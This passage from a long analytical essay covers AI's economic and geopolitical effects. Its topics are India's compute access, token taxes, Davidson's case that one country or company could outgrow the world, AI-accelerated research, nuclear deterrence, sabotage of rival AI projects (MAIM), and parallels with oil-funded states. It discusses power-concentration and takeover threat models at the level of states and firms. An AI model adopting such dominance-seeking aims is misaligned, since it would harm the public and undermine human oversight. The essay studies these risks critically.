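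By early 2026 the mission offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 AI chips at roughly 75 cents an hour. Not all were Nvidia H100s, but even if they had been, they would have provided less than half the compute at Horinger. In late 2025 Google and Microsoft announced investments in India of $15 billion and $17.5 billion, together 26 times the mission's budget. India will host far more compute as a result, but it will mainly rent out sites and buy services from the companies that own the chips.

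Indian consumers pay very little for AI. OpenAI introduced a plan at 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month in August 2025, then made it free for a year from that November. Indian businesses mostly pay the same dollar prices for models as American businesses, which takes up a larger share of their smaller revenues. If 100 million Indians eventually paid $4.50 a month, they would spend $5.4 billion a year, and most of it would go abroad.

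Exports matter much more to India than the hypothetical subscription bill. Its software and business-services companies earned about $224 billion abroad in the year to March 2025 and employed nearly six million people, including those who serve the home market. Much of their work is programming, testing and customer support, which AI does increasingly well. A 10% fall in these exports would cost $22 billion, four times the subscription bill. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of the companies, announced in 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, though it blamed mismatched skills rather than AI. Indian software engineers could also win business by using AI to do more for the same price, but they could still lose their foreign customers, as India's weavers once did.

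India has its own models. The government lent Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for six months to train models for Indian languages. At 75 cents per chip per hour, that comes to $13.5 million, compared with about $45 million at a commercial rate of $2.50. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Kimi K2.5. The model is useful for a voice assistant in Tamil or Marathi, but it can't replace a frontier model for writing software for export.

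### What a shared computing centre would cost

Countries poorer than India could pool their money, as UNDP suggests. Whether owning chips together is cheaper than renting them depends mostly on how much of the time the chips are used. Suppose a shared centre has 1,000 chips that cost $50 million with their building and network, last five years, and need $5 million a year for power and staff. The centre then costs $15 million a year. An hour of use on one chip costs $2.14 if customers use the chips 80% of the time, about what a commercial cloud charges, and $8.56 if they use them 20% of the time.

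A small country's universities may not have enough work for 1,000 chips, but five countries together might. Sharing would also spread the cost of engineers, who are hard to keep when foreign companies pay several times as much. A centre this size could adapt open-weight models, run them for hospitals and ministries, and keep sensitive records at home. It could not train a frontier model, and its owners would still need American chips. For most governments, insurance against a cutoff and training their own people are stronger reasons to build one than saving money.

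### Taxing AI where people use it

Irwin and colleagues propose "token taxes", a percentage added to what an AI company bills for tokens. At 10%, the government would collect 10 cents on each $1 billed. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, wherever the data centre is. The tax would apply only to AI companies above some revenue threshold and only to sales to final customers, so a business buying AI to provide its own service would not pay it.

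Part of the motive is the loss of taxes on work, which the IMF also fears. Irwin and colleagues borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour:

$$\max\frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, raising capital's share from 40% to 80% cuts the maximum from 46% of GDP to 18%. This drop matters less in India, where only a small minority of workers pay income tax.

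AI companies might report fewer tokens than they sold, so the cloud company running the model would check their figures in up to three stages. First it would compare the reported tokens with its own records. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, as Norway does with standard prices for oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are unsolved technical problems, so for now only the third, which is the most intrusive, would work.

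The auditing may be unnecessary, because a tax office can find out the size of a bill and tax a percentage of it without counting tokens. India already charges 18% tax on digital services from abroad, and many other countries have a similar tax. A simple surcharge would be easier to collect than the scheme in the paper.

The exemptions are a bigger problem. Ten per cent of the hypothetical $5.4 billion in Indian subscriptions would be $540 million a year, more than twice the IndiaAI Mission's average annual spending. But free subscriptions would raise nothing, and much of the industry's revenue comes from businesses, which would be exempt. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would also pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to catch such companies, though a poor country might prefer to leave this gap open because it would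 protect local models, as a tariff would.

Who would bear the tax is also uncertain. If chips are scarce worldwide, local customers may pay it, as in the example of the importing country. Irwin and colleagues accept that higher prices could push out people who can barely afford AI, and that slower adoption would mean losing some of AI's benefits. They propose starting the tax only once AI companies' profits become very large. They also consider a tax on computing operations, which would be easier to audit, but its revenue would halve whenever developers found a way to do the same work with half the computing.

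The objection most likely to be decisive is that the United States can stop the tax. It threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. India abolished its levy on online advertising in April 2025, during trade negotiations, and Canada scrapped its digital services tax that June after Trump broke off trade talks. Irwin and colleagues answer that a coalition would be harder to pressure, and that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. That argument holds for the EU, which is one of America's largest markets, but the United States could much more easily ignore a group of small African economies.

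### Bargaining with things that AI companies need

Taiwan's chip factories give it bargaining power even without a frontier model. The Netherlands has similar power through ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Rivals would need many years and tens of billions of dollars to replace either ASML or the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

Both countries have found this power awkward to use. The Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, but under American pressure, and the machines contain American parts that the US government could withhold. In a January 2026 trade deal, the United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. Much of that will pay for chip factories, each of which makes Taiwan slightly less indispensable.

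China has gained more from its minerals. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and chipmaking. In November both governments suspended their measures for a year. China was able to change an American export rule this way because it refines most of the world's rare earths and could survive the loss of sales for longer than American factories could do without the metals.

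Few poor countries are in the same position. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and when it halted exports in 2025 the price more than doubled. But cobalt is used mainly in batteries, buyers can switch to types that don't need it, and Congo lost export income during the halt. India's strongest bargaining advantage is probably its market of more than a billion people, which explains why American companies give their products away there. India could ask for local data centres, guaranteed notice before any cutoff, or training for its engineers, but it has to do so before its companies and schools come to depend on those products.

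### Whether cheap access is worth more than ownership

Optimists reply that poor countries should worry less about owning AI than about using it. A clinic with too few doctors benefits from a cheap second opinion no matter who owns the model. Two trials published in 2025 give this argument some support.

In a study that OpenAI helped run, Robert Korom and colleagues tested an assistant built on an OpenAI model at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. The assistant read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

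In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank gave randomly chosen secondary pupils six weeks of after-school English practice with Microsoft's Copilot and a teacher. The pupils' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 59% of classmates. The other pupils got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teacher and the extra hours of practice.

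The clinics and schools needed a good model, an internet connection and trained staff, and owning chips would not have improved their results. A government with $50 million would probably help more people by paying for those three things than by building a computing centre. An open-weight model on a rented server could be a backup if the supplier withdrew.

The gains could also be large compared with the losses. India's economy produces about $4 trillion a year, so if cheap AI made it 1% more productive, the extra $40 billion would exceed the $22 billion lost from a 10% fall in software and service exports. But patients, pupils and small businesses across the country would share the gain, while the loss would fall on a few cities and a few million workers.

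## Whether one country could outgrow all the others

Cheap AI could make India richer even if Indians owned none of it. But if the country that owned the AI grew much faster, India's share of world output could shrink towards nothing while Indian incomes rose every year. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson considers whether this could happen to every country except the leader. He assumes a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work through robots. The leading country would keep growing faster than the others, without needing to attack anyone, until it had what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world.

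### Growth that feeds on itself

The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. If both grew 3% a year forever, that ratio would never change. This is exponential growth, and when every country grows at the same rate, each one's share of the world economy stays the same.

Davidson expects AGI to make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A country today can spend its output on more factories, but it can't manufacture people to staff them. With AGI it could build the workers too, and they would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. That loop alone would give fast but steady growth. Growth keeps speeding up if the larger workforce also improves the technology. Davidson illustrates this with

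$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output, $t$ is time in years and $k$ is a constant. Under this formula the growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts at 100 and grows 3% in its first year, while another starts at 50 and grows 1.5%. After 20 years they produce 250 and 71. After 30 years they produce 1,000 and 91, and the leader is 11 times as large instead of twice as large. The formula gives infinite output after 33 years, which is impossible, so at best it describes the period before growth runs into physical limits.

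A lead can also be measured in years. In a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson calculates that a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both follow the same accelerating path and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large, even though the rival is still only 14 years behind.

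### Why the leader needs half the world economy

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone. But countries that trade share their machines and ideas, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. If the United States, with about 25% of world output, cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Above that share, it could do so even if all the others boycotted it.

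He thinks the United States could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to 73%. Britain is a weak precedent, though, because it took four centuries and started from a tiny share, so its rivals had much less reason to stop it early.

A bloc of countries could reach half of world output sooner than a single country could. Davidson's figures put the combined share of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia at about 50.5%. If Canada alone left, the rest would fall below half. In June 2026 the US government cut off British and French users, as well as Chinese users, from Anthropic's best models, which the leader of a close economic bloc would be unlikely to do.

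The United States would also have difficulty growing on its own, because it can't make advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Davidson suggests that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. But the losses would probably be unequal, because a leader whose growth depended on new chips would suffer more than a country that mostly grew food. Davidson considers a gradual separation more likely, in which the leader replaces its foreign suppliers one at a time.

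### What a delay in copying is worth

Suppose the leader has 25% of world output and grows 25% a year, while the rest of the world grows 3%. The rates are invented, and constant for simplicity. After $t$ years the leader's share $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1.25}{1.03}\right)^t$$

The leader produces more than half of world output after just under 6 years and more than 90% after about 17. By then the rest of the world produces 65% more than it did at the start, so on average the other countries have fallen far behind the leader but have not become poorer in absolute terms.

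If the rest of the world learns to grow at 25% after five years, the leader's share stops rising at about 47%, just below the half it needs. The other countries could then still form a larger bloc. The table shows where the leader's share stops rising for other delays and growth rates.

| Delay before the rest grows as fast | Leader grows 25% a year | Leader doubles every year | Leader doubles every month |
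|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 28% | 73% |
| 1 year | 29% | 39% | over 99% |
| 2 years | 33% | 56% | over 99% |
| 5 years | 47% | 90% | over 99% |

The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the frontier. A three-month lead would add less than one percentage point to the leading country's share of world output if its economy grew 25% a year, and would take that share past half if its economy doubled every month. But a country also needs factories to turn a copied model into output, and Britain's rivals took decades to build theirs.

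### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson expects a lot of copying unless someone makes a great effort to prevent it. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, with a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made similar models much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the outputs they buy, and engineers can take a robot apart to learn how it works. AI companies would also want foreign customers, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build robots in existing German factories. Because the robots are in Germany, the German government can tax them, even if an American company takes much of the profit.

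To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that make its own companies richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate the world, or if democracies jointly decided to shut out authoritarian countries. Controls on chip exports are already a step toward the second.

In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a forecaster behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued that other countries would copy the leader's technology too slowly for it to matter. If AI sped up the leader's technological progress 100-fold, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. German engineers working at human speed would need months to understand a new machine, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop once AI systems had replaced the human researchers whom spies can recruit.

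Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention 100 times, it should speed up copying about as much. The remaining disagreement was whether the followers would have good AI of their own. He granted that a six-month gap could be enormous during very fast progress, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who each think four times as fast. But he expects the rapid improvement in software to end before most of the physical growth happens, which would give followers time. Suppliers such as ASML could also hold out for a high price and sell to the second-placed AI company six months later.

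Davidson's reply applies only to countries that can buy or download AI close to the frontier, not to those that have lost access. Most users lost little from the June 2026 order at today's pace of growth, but in a period of very fast growth, a similar order could do permanent damage in 18 days.

A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. One such resource is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share even after other countries had caught up in technology. This depends on space industry that doesn't exist, and on other countries letting it happen.

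### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

A hundredfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the research that improves AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this process can sustain itself on a fixed number of chips only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms then let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the cycle repeats.

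Suppose each doubling of effort brought 0.7 of a doubling in quality. The first doubling would lead to another 0.7, then 0.49, and so on, and the process would fade after a total of about 3.3 doublings, a tenfold gain. If each doubling of effort instead brought 1.2 doublings in quality, each round would be bigger than the last until something else ran short. 80,000 Hours reports that estimates from past research leave both possibilities open, with a good chance that the true value is above 1.

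Even without that loop, the supply of AI labour is growing very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that this supply is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, and forecasts a century of technological progress in under ten years. The forecast assumes that more thinking reliably produces more technology, but many discoveries also need experiments, which take time and equipment.

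*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the early stages of the loop may have begun, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. The economic forecaster Damon Binder writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But he has tried to automate his own research job and failed.

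OpenAI's internal figures are more precise. Its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks in October, double the rate in March, but they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to customers. Suppose AI did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before. She would work 1.85 times as fast, or less if she had to check the results. She could work 100 times as fast only if AI did at least 99% of the work. The success rate is rising quickly, but that is weak evidence of how hard the last few per cent will be to automate.

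### How fast factories and robots could multiply

A company that trains a better model can run millions of copies almost immediately, but Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that even with a perfect robot design, a company would need years to build millions of robots. The speed of physical construction therefore matters at least as much as the speed of research. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not. That should worry a country with excellent models but few factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility of an authoritarian country losing the race to AGI but winning the industrial race that follows. China is the obvious candidate because it makes nearly a third of the world's manufactured goods.

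Binder tried to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from every other industry, along with the buildings and machines each one uses. Binder replaced the workers in this model of the economy with robots and chips, then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. Output would double about once a year, with no new inventions. If half of it went to consumption, output would double every 20 months.

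The cost of robots barely slows this growth because robots are cheap compared with wages. A $30,000 robot that does $30 of work an hour, day and night, earns back its price in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output would double in a little over two years, according to his technical account, *The AI industrial explosion*.

His argument about raw materials is fairly convincing. Mining is only about 1% of output, so worse ores would raise costs without stopping growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could still double in about two years at today's costs.

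It is less certain that chip production could keep up. One reader of the technical account thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be difficult and might become the main bottleneck, though it probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that expanding the industry's production can make up for longer waits. He conceded that he had not studied the bottleneck in detail and that it might not be visible in his data, which could include it in a broader industry. An average for the whole electronics industry is a poor guide to how fast advanced chip production could grow, because one company makes the machines that print the best chips.

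Growth would also be much slower at first, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machines that make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. So a two-year lead would matter less early on. During the first four years, it would give a country only about 1.4 times as much electricity as its follower. Binder notes that once output doubles every year, the same lead means four times as much output.

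Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the most detailed forecast on the other side in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They expect automation to speed up growth for at least 75 years, but very slowly. Production consists of many tasks, and a shortage in any one of them holds back the rest, so output is limited by the tasks that people still do slowly, which they call "weak links". In their main simulation, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Even if the United States got that full gain and no other country got any, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 25.7% by 2040 and 28.4% by 2060, which is too little to outgrow the rest of the world.

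Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes a similar point with software, which accounts for about 2% of American spending. Making all software free would help, but people would still need land, energy and physical goods.

The two forecasts differ mostly because they assume different technology. Binder starts from AI that can do all the work in factories and mines. Jones and Tonetti extend the past pace of automation, which they measured partly by asking ChatGPT how many tasks machines did in each period. They warn that their results are preliminary and likely to change. Their caution about weak links is sensible for the next few years, when people will still do plenty of essential work, but it is less reassuring about AGI. Binder observes that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output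 could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But the yearly doubling can't be a forecast for 2040, because Binder gives no date for AGI.

### A military lead and nuclear weapons

A country might turn better AI into military power long before it produced half of the world's output. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that rapid advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Its main concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), mentions missile defences, advanced drones and destructive cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the ability to keep inventing weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon.

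A country could gain a lead in hacking first, because hacking needs no factories. That lead might be short, since defenders can repair their systems and the best open-weight models are only six or seven months behind at hacking. A lead in research takes longer to turn into weapons, because the weapons still have to be built. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in everything from shells to drones, and to need very few soldiers. A small country with automated factories could then outgun a much more populous one.

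Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objects that none of this gives complete domination over a country with nuclear weapons. In an exchange with Davidson that appears under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he points out that the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. The United States still can't dictate to either, because both could do it terrible damage. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours. Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. An AI leader could remove that ability in three ways:

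- destroying all of the rival's weapons at once
- disabling the networks that carry the order to launch
- stopping the surviving missiles in flight

Submarines make the first of these very hard. The ocean is huge, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, but the other side could use decoys, jam the sensors or build quieter submarines. The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same moment. If a rival had ten at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would find all ten only 60% of the time. Even with a 99% chance of finding each one, it would miss at least one about 10% of the time, and a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads.

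Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that these tasks are possible but have so far been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender. Pimpale expects AI to make military equipment about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford swarms of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

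Pimpale's own figures make the tenfold saving look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, research takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI did both for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require the cost of making and launching the rockets to fall by about 70–80%. Pimpale has some reason to expect savings there. Star trackers, which tell a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 although their parts may cost only a few thousand.

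Most interceptors in orbit would also be over the wrong part of the planet at any given moment. If only one in 50 were close enough to reach a missile, stopping one more missile would take 50 more interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost $5 million, five times as much as the missile. Pimpale is right that a big enough lead in AI could eventually threaten deterrence. But the leader would have to build several of these huge systems in full view of its rivals, who could respond with more missiles or with threats long before the systems were finished.

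Nuclear deterrence makes invasion or the overthrow of a government very risky, but it doesn't protect a country's share of trade or influence abroad. North Korea is safe from conquest and still extremely poor. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest would depend on a protector or on the leading country's restraint.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to act before the leading country can build superintelligence. In the stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, and fear of that sabotage should deter it. The attacks could range from hacking a data centre to bombing it or its power supply, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

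Physical attacks on data centres are possible. Iran damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but those were close to Iran, which was already at war. Bombing a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own soil, so sabotage by hacking is much more likely.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose a government thinks it has a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence despite sabotage and values success at 100. If failure leaves it no worse off than giving up, it should try. The threat would deter it only if failure left it at least 43 worse off than giving up, since $0.3 \times 100 = 30$ and $0.7 \times 43 \approx 30$. Hendrycks and Khoja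 answer that sabotage could still slow the project down and that protecting the project would take money and time. That is a good case for using sabotage to delay a rival, but it doesn't show that the threat would stop the rival from trying.

Rivals also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they may not see each other's progress clearly enough. A missed breakthrough would make the threat useless, and a false alarm could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on inspections and make clear what they would attack, above all a large group of AIs designing their successors without human help. They expect such a group to take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take only days or weeks, in which case inspectors would arrive too late.

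In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether superintelligence would bring dominance at all. China was only about six months behind when he wrote, and a rival might steal the finished model. Lawfare adds that new weapons have historically spread quickly to other countries able to build them. The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years after 1945, partly because of Soviet spies, and it did not gain control of the Soviet Union in that time. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would decide anything at today's pace, but they apply less to a period in which AI speeds up research a hundredfold.

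The belief that one country could outgrow all the others could be dangerous even if it is false. Rendall and colleagues warn that countries racing for dominance may cut corners on safety. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* by Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommends making the AI industry and its supplies resilient enough to survive attacks, so that a rival gains less by striking first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* by Mazarr, a RAND expert, proposes mutual restraint and assurances instead of threats of preventive war. Both proposals would leave a country that is behind more secure than MAIM would, provided the leading country kept its promises.

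### Whether a company could outgrow its own country

In an appendix, Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, including its own country. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. Copying would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can more easily refuse to sell anything that helps its competitors.

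To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would need more physical capital than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories and had nine months before rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month to pass that total, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expects capital to double in about a year just after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the company might have better AI and more time than he had assumed, and suggested that a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital might be the most plausible starting point. Reaching $400 trillion in six months would mean doubling about every 17 days, and he would still bet against a company outgrowing the world.

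Long before that, the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in. In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed an order to withdraw its best models within about 90 minutes, and neither its products nor its wealth allowed it to refuse. A company building more factories than the rest of its country would be much easier to notice than a jailbreak, and the police and army could reach the factories. The company would have better prospects if the government relied on its AI to run the police and army, or if the company and the government were working together.

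## Oil states and citizens whose work the government does not need

A government can restrain a company because police officers, soldiers and officials carry out its orders. These people can also refuse, just as workers can strike, so even dictators have to keep many of them fairly content. AI might do their work without refusing. No country has automated its workforce yet, but some governments have relied mostly on oil money for decades and needed little from their citizens. These countries provide the best available evidence on whether people lose political influence when rulers stop depending on them.

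### Why taxes might lead to representation

A rent is income far above the cost of producing something, such as the profit on oil that costs $10 a barrel to pump and sells for $70. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents, mostly from foreign buyers. In early modern England and France, rulers who wanted more tax had to bargain with taxpayers, who asked for a say in government in return. According to rentier-state theory, a ruler with enough oil can fund the government without making this bargain.

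The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, distinguishes three ways in which oil might protect an authoritarian government:

- Rentier effect: the government taxes people lightly, so they demand less of it. It also buys support with jobs and subsidies, and keeps independent groups from forming.
- Repression effect: the government can afford more soldiers and police.
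- Modernisation effect: the country gets richer without the spread of education and skilled work that normally helps people to organise and bargain.

The modernisation effect is closest to the worry about AI because it concerns people's work rather than their taxes. Some specialists also doubt the tax explanation. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy.

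### Norway and Saudi Arabia before and after oil

Norway had a parliament from 1814, and all adults could vote by 1913. When drillers found its first big oil field in 1969, the country already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Saudi Arabia's first king finished uniting the country by conquest in 1932, and an American company struck oil there in 1938. The kingdom had few officials at the time, and it still has no elected parliament.

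Oil provides about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue and 30% of Norway's, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Norway produces roughly twice as much oil and gas per resident as Saudi Arabia, but its government relies on them less because it also taxes its people heavily.

Both governments spend generously on their citizens. Saudis get free health care and education and pay no income tax on their wages. Norway offers similar services, and puts most of its oil money into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025. The two countries differ in how much say citizens have in government. In early 2011, as protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages, or nearly $7,000 per citizen. His government also banned demonstrations. Freedom House,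 an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gives Norway almost full marks and Saudi Arabia fewer than 10.

This contrast fits the theory, but it can't show that oil caused the difference. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it had oil and might have remained one without it. Jordan has very little oil, but its king still holds most of the power.

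### Ross's statistics

Ross therefore compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using 2,183 yearly observations. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy, and estimated how its score depended on conditions five years earlier. Leaving out some of the terms, his result was

$$D_t = 0.253\,D_{t-5} - 0.0346\,O_{t-5} - 0.0459\,M_{t-5} + 0.922\,\ln(y_{t-5}) + \dots$$

where $D$ is the democracy score, $O$ is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, $M$ is the same for other minerals, and $y$ is income per person. The omitted terms allow for the year, the Muslim share of the population, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

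A country whose fuel exports are 45% of GDP, as Angola's and Nigeria's were in the mid-1990s, loses about 1.5 points over five years. A quarter of each score carries over into the next, so the loss would grow to about two points if the country stayed that reliant on oil. That is considerable, but much smaller than the gap between Norway's score and Saudi Arabia's. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

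Oil also raises incomes, and higher incomes favour democracy. Ross calculated the net effect of a field producing $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people. The country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if income per person started at $800, but by only 0.16 if it started at $8,000. Oil should therefore pose little threat to rich democracies, which is consistent with Norway's experience.

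The evidence on how oil supports dictatorship is weaker. If oil worked mainly by keeping taxes low, its estimated effect should nearly vanish once the equation includes taxes, but it fell by only 17%. Including government spending reduced it by 7%, and including military spending by 6%. Taxes also stopped mattering when Ross measured them two or three years earlier instead of one. The bargain over taxes may well be real, but it seems to explain only a small part of the link between oil and dictatorship. Arguments about AI that rest mainly on tax revenue have the same weakness.

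### Why Haber and Menaldo found no curse

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion, using data on 168 countries from 1800 to 2006. Ross had mostly compared countries with one another. Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, and with neighbours that had little oil, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil. They found no lasting harm to democracy, and some of their tests suggested a slight benefit.

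The estimated effect of oil depends on what an oil-producing country is compared with. Suppose one country scores 1 both before and after finding oil, while another never finds oil and always scores 7. Comparing the two suggests that oil lowers the score by six points, but comparing the first country with its own past suggests that oil has no effect. The second method is better at ruling out slow-changing causes such as religion or colonial history. Ross had tried a version of it and reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant.

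Oil's effect on democracy also depends on the period. In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and models. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil industries and began to collect the rents themselves. A study that assumes oil had the same effect for two centuries averages the two periods together and can miss the change.

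Other methods give some support to this account. In 2017 the political scientist Ranjit Lall used statistical estimates to fill in missing figures, which matter because secretive governments are often authoritarian. He too found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. Kristopher Ramsay got consistent results from changes in oil income caused by natural disasters in other oil-producing regions, which a country's own politics could not have produced.

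Oil therefore seems likely to have had a real but limited political effect since about 1980. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) narrows his earlier claim, arguing that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Even this claim has exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Dunning argues that a state with oil money has less need to tax the rich, so the rich are less afraid of letting everyone vote. AI might have the reverse effect. If rich people own it, taxing them would be the obvious way for voters to share in the income, which would give the owners more reason to resist democracy.

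### From oil revenue to AI revenue

Drago and Laine apply the theory of the oil state to AI. In their account, a few companies and governments control AI because it takes so much capital to build. Employers replace workers with it, and the state comes to rely on taxing AI companies instead of wages. Schools, roads and fair courts then stop paying for themselves, because they no longer increase what people pay in tax. Governments cut them, and people without income or useful skills cannot force governments to reverse the cuts.

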